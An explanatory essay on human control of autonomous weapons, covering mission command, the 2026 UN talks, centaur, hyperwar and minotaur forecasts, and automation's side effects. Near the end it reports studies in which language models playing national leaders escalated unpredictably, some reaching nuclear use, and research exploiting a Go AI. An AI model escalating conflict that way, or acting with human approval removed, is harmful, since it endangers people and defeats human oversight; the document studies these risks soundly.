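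Their model is mission command, which most Western armies claim to practise. A commander explains the intended result, sets the acceptable risk, rules and constraints, then leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve the result. For the trench, the instructions might name the stretch of ground, allow 20 minutes, limit the ammunition, forbid firing at anyone without a weapon, and tell the robots to withdraw if they lose contact with each other. The commander would exercise judgment through these instructions, and the robots would have to treat them as binding.

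Mission command fits Directive 3000.09 well, since the directive also provides for human judgment in planning an attack, not only at the moment of firing. It is also more honest than calling a supervisor a controller when they have two seconds to object. But mission command depends on things that a robot may not have. Hepworth and colleagues list principles such as mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and ask whether a machine can meet them. For several, their answer is "yes and no". A robot may not know, as a lieutenant would without being told, that an order to clear a trench lapses if the war ended that morning.

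A lieutenant can refuse an unlawful order, and can face a court martial for obeying one. Under mission command, subordinates keep part of the responsibility for their own choices. A machine can't be held responsible, so that share must pass to the people who wrote the instructions, tested the software and ordered the launch. The instructions would need to spell out much more than orders to a human platoon do, and the robots could follow some of them, such as an order to accept surrenders, only as far as their software allowed.

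### The UN talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states agreed to give a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules concluded by the end of 2026.

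About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had formally proposed negotiations. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Supporters also worry about harm to civilians, about who would be accountable, and about cheap autonomous weapons reaching armed groups and criminals. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would allow a ship's defences against missiles but outlaw the trench robots, regardless of their test results.

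The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules. The American government has argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians, so a ban could lead to more deaths. That may be true for some tasks, but it needs evidence of performance for each weapon. Russia has long held that existing law is sufficient. At the conference it also raised procedural objections that led organisers to cancel some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited by the Greek site InfoCom.

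Some countries are hard to place in either camp. Ukraine, which has more practical experience with armed robots than almost any other country, was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, the Ukrainian site LB.ua reports. China publicly backed a ban in 2018, but its criteria for a banned weapon are so narrow that the ban would cover almost no real weapons. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible.

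A month before the conference, 163 states, an overwhelming majority, had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single government can block them, and the same rule will apply when the experts finish their work in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty that way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it.

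## Will human-machine teaming last or give way to machines alone?

Military writers give three main answers. Some expect people to stay in most missions because they supply judgement that machines lack. Others expect the speed of combat, the number of machines and the loss of radio links to push people out of most decisions. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect people to stay on the battlefield but take orders from machines.

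### Centaurs

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known case for lasting human-machine teams in his 2016 essay *Centaur Warfighting*. He used the centaur, half human and half horse, as an image for teams in which people supply flexibility and machines supply speed and precision. A passage quoted in *Conscientious Centaurs* calls such teams "hybrid cognitive architectures".

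Scharre's essay distinguishes three jobs: operating a weapon, judging whether an attack is right, and stepping in when the weapon malfunctions. A better machine can take over the first job and leave the other two to a person, so his argument still holds even if software outperforms people on average.

Scharre's model for human-machine teaming was C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can find and destroy them by itself, but US doctrine has a person authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre accepted that fully autonomous weapons might have some role and that supervisors might approve fewer engagements as fighting sped up. He later told 80,000 Hours that the tempo of war might exceed what people can manage, perhaps after several decades. He therefore expects teams to be best for most tasks for a long time, but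 not necessarily forever.

Craig Martell, chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin and formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, defended human-machine teaming at an Axios conference in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, he doubts that statistical methods, even at today's scale, will produce "cognitive machines", so he says people should learn a system's errors and limits before deciding to deploy it. His ideal team is a pilot flying with a protective swarm of autonomous aircraft.

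Lockheed builds the F-35 fighter, so it benefits if pilots remain central. But according to 72news.ru's *В Lockheed Martin спрогнозировали союз людей и ИИ в войнах будущего*, the company also plans an F-35 that can fly without a pilot, so it could make money either way. A weakness in Martell's argument is that a machine needn't be "cognitive" to beat people at a narrow job, as the best planning tool in DASH 3 did.

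American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) offers some support for human-machine teaming in staff work. Researchers compared ways of building AI agents into a military staff, using scenarios that included Chinese missile strikes and an invasion of Taiwan. In the best design, people stayed in the loop and worked with the agents to continually revise a menu of options for the commander. This is evidence about planning, where a commander may have hours, and is of little use for judging guns that must fire within seconds.

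### Hyperwar

In 2017, the retired Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, predicted a kind of conflict they called hyperwar. They defined it, as quoted by the American Security Project, as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop. Husain and Allen expect people to give broad instructions and machines to plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of decisions without further input.

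Husain was more cautious in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He expected surveillance aircraft to become autonomous first and thought that firing might need a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and small wars. He said that reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

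David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, made a similar forecast in a podcast released on 8 October 2026. He predicted AI "staff officers" within four years and the first networks that join many autonomous systems, according to Capital's *Fost șef CIA*. Sensors would send data to a command network, which would direct weapons with little or no human involvement. He gave NDTV the example of an AI agent that monitors the air picture, detects an incoming drone, and chooses and launches an interceptor. He also said that warfare was not yet truly autonomous, even in Ukraine.

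Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan think that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, they argue that jamming is already cutting operators off from their machines and that whole formations will soon coordinate without people. But Hvylya's *Autonomous trinkets* notes that they also want new units designed around human-machine teams, and Kurir's *Bivši šef CIA otkrio šta nas čeka 2030* reports that they want life-and-death decisions to stay essentially human in democracies.

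These views are compatible only if people make those decisions before launch, by choosing what the machines may attack. That would give people much less control than Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has promised. He says people will always decide what to strike and when, the Turkish site Webtekno reports.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects that AI will fight the opening battles of a major war alone, and that any force that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. Officers would write the commander's intent beforehand, perhaps in tens of thousands of pages. People would still decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war, but machines could respond to an attack without waiting for human approval.

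Lacey's forecast depends on AI that matches people at every mental task, or comes close to doing so in warfare. He concedes that such a system might collapse when it met something outside its training data. An enemy would look for that weakness, and in his scenario nobody would be able to notice the collapse and intervene.

The argument from drone numbers is easier to check. If 600 drones ask for permission to strike within one minute and each decision takes ten seconds, the force needs 100 people to respond. One person could instead approve a group of targets, so a human would still decide, but on the group rather than on each target. Jamming is a less decisive argument because Ukrainian pilots can also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect.

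### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke chose the image of the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, because AI has advanced faster at mental tasks than robots have at crossing mud or handling objects. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. The goods have no fixed places, so people couldn't find them without the software.

In the military version, soldiers tow and load a gun while a computer picks the target and aims. Sailors service a ship's engines while software chooses its route. An infantry soldier wears a headset that marks threats using data from drones and sensors the soldier can't see. Ignoring the headset could endanger the whole squad, so the soldier gradually comes to treat its advice as an order.

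A person who must approve every shot may therefore still be part of a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect this is true of C-RAM, Scharre's own example, because its operators are unlikely to contradict the machine. Records of the shots that operators refused could show whether they are right.

The DASH 3 results and the US Army's trouble with off-road driving fit the prediction. But Ukraine's supply robots have spread quickly with the opposite arrangement, in which the machine does the physical work and a person does the thinking. A wheeled robot with a remote driver can haul ammunition without being as nimble as a soldier.

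Minotaurs also face the moral objection that a machine with power to send people to their deaths would treat them merely as tools. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals already send soldiers to die for larger purposes, though they admit the unease remains. They add that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to give people orders will struggle to explain why machines may kill people.

### How chess teams lost their advantage

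Chess is the usual example of successful human-machine teams, or centaurs. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and mixed teams did better than the strongest computers alone. The winners, American amateurs Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computer help. They were skilled at choosing which program to consult in which position, a good example of calibrated trust.

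The advantage gradually faded. As programs made fewer mistakes, a person who overruled one became more likely to replace a good move with a worse one. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself and beat a leading conventional program. Correspondence chess players are allowed to consult programs for days, and nearly all their top-level games now end in draws, which leaves little room for a person to add anything.

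So a team's advantage can last for years and then disappear because the machine improves, which is a reason to repeat experiments such as DASH with each generation of software.

### How war differs from chess

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, commanders have to guess at much of what the enemy has and intends. But hidden information alone doesn't keep people useful. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, a game of concealed cards and bluffing.

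The lack of repeat trials is probably a greater obstacle. Pluribus could practise poker against copies of itself, and every hand had a clear result. Armies fight few wars and can't replay any of them. Sparrow and Henschke think machines would already direct operations better than people if war were only a matter of moving units on a screen. Simulations still misrepresent weapons, terrain and the people who live there. The human role is less secure where simulations are good, as they are for some air combat.

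Deception can defeat even a machine that is far better than people on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and beat a similar Go program in 14 games out of 15. This is good evidence for keeping a person who can recognise an absurd mistake, if that person has time to act.

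The aims of a war change too. A commander may want a bridge destroyed on Monday and need it on Thursday, after the enemy has retreated. US Marine Corps doctrine, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" because someone must first recognise what the problem is. Lindsay (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict have frustrated ambitious military automation since the Cold War. He expects forces that adopt AI to need more elaborate institutions to support it, so automation could create new jobs for people while removing others.

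### The fear of being slower

Armed forces may remove people before the evidence supports it because they fear that a rival will do so first. In September 2026, speakers at a US conference on air and space warfare argued that the military had to prepare for fast, reckless enemy AI that might operate with less oversight. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that Michael Hiatt wants people to start in the loop of counter-drone defences and end up outside it. Hiatt is chief technology officer of Epirus, which sells such defences.

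Suppose two rivals would each prefer that both keep human approval rather than both drop it. If each gains by dropping it whatever the other does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both will drop it and end up worse off. If each gains by dropping it only when the other has done so, both can keep it, but each needs to know that the other is keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a force could change a software setting in minutes without outsiders noticing, so each side may plan as if the other has dropped human approval.

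Public forecasts add to this fear and give defence ministries that believe them a reason to hurry. In *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, Hauschild (2026) reports that Petraeus said there is currently "no defence" against drone swarms and that whoever gets them first will have made a leap forward.

Removing human approval gives a force little advantage when the rest of the attack is slow. The hyperwar argument is therefore strong for missile defence but much weaker for a planned attack on a trench. Even in missile defence, speed helps only when the machine identifies its targets correctly, as the Patriot accidents showed.

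### What people forget

The human share of a team's work can also shrink because people get worse at doing it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies with less and less practice.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Military supervisors would need the same kind of skill to notice that a machine's assessment of a situation was wrong.

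Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

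If a military reviewer who caught half of a machine's errors lost skill at the same rate, the reviewer would catch only about 39 percent of them. The machine would then look better relative to the team, so commanders would have a stronger case for removing the reviewer even though the machine had not improved.

The problem may be worse for the next generation. Today's battle managers learned to plan by hand, but a lieutenant who has only ever chosen from a ranked list lacks that experience. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* warns that the pursuit of speed could create almost irreversible brittleness. Lacey wants officers to study war more deeply than ever, even though he expects machines to do the fighting. It is unclear how they would reach that depth without practice.

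### When machines react to machines

If both sides automate, a small incident could escalate before anyone understands it. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia. Players changed how autonomously their forces operated to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines might be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. One wargame can reveal this danger but can't show how likely it is.

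A similar accident happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down by hundreds of points within minutes. An exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No comparable body can stop two opposing armies at once, so they would have to agree on pauses in advance or build delays into their own systems.

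Newer studies have tested language models as national leaders, so they bear more on Petraeus's AI staff officers than on weapons that react to each other. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put more recent models through 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of them.

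Payne's scenarios were about nuclear confrontation from the start, and no real cities were at stake, so the 95 percent figure is a poor estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. These studies still give good reason to keep such models out of decisions about retaliation.

Removing soldiers from the scene can also make restraint easier. In June 2019, Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a drone. An automatic response would have left him no chance to make that decision.

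### Which tasks would go first?

| Forecast | Machine-only first | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Defence against missiles and shells, when there is no time for approval | Judging attacks and stepping in after malfunctions |
| Hyperwar | Surveillance flights, cyber operations and drone interception, then attacks by large formations | Setting aims and limits, and deciding to start a war |
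| Minotaur | Ranking targets, choosing ships' routes and controlling air defences | Loading, repairs and clearing buildings, under a machine's direction |

The minotaur row lists functions within a mission because Sparrow and Henschke expect people to remain at the scene for most fighting on land and at sea.

All three forecasts allow for early automation of air defence, which Phalanx has provided since 1980, so more automatic interceptors in Ukraine would be weak evidence for any one of them. Attacks on land would better distinguish the forecasts. In an assault on a trench, Scharre's approach would keep an operator who can refuse a shot, while Lacey's would send in robots with written instructions and no one able to interrupt them. Sparrow and Henschke would expect soldiers still to enter the trench, following directions from software.
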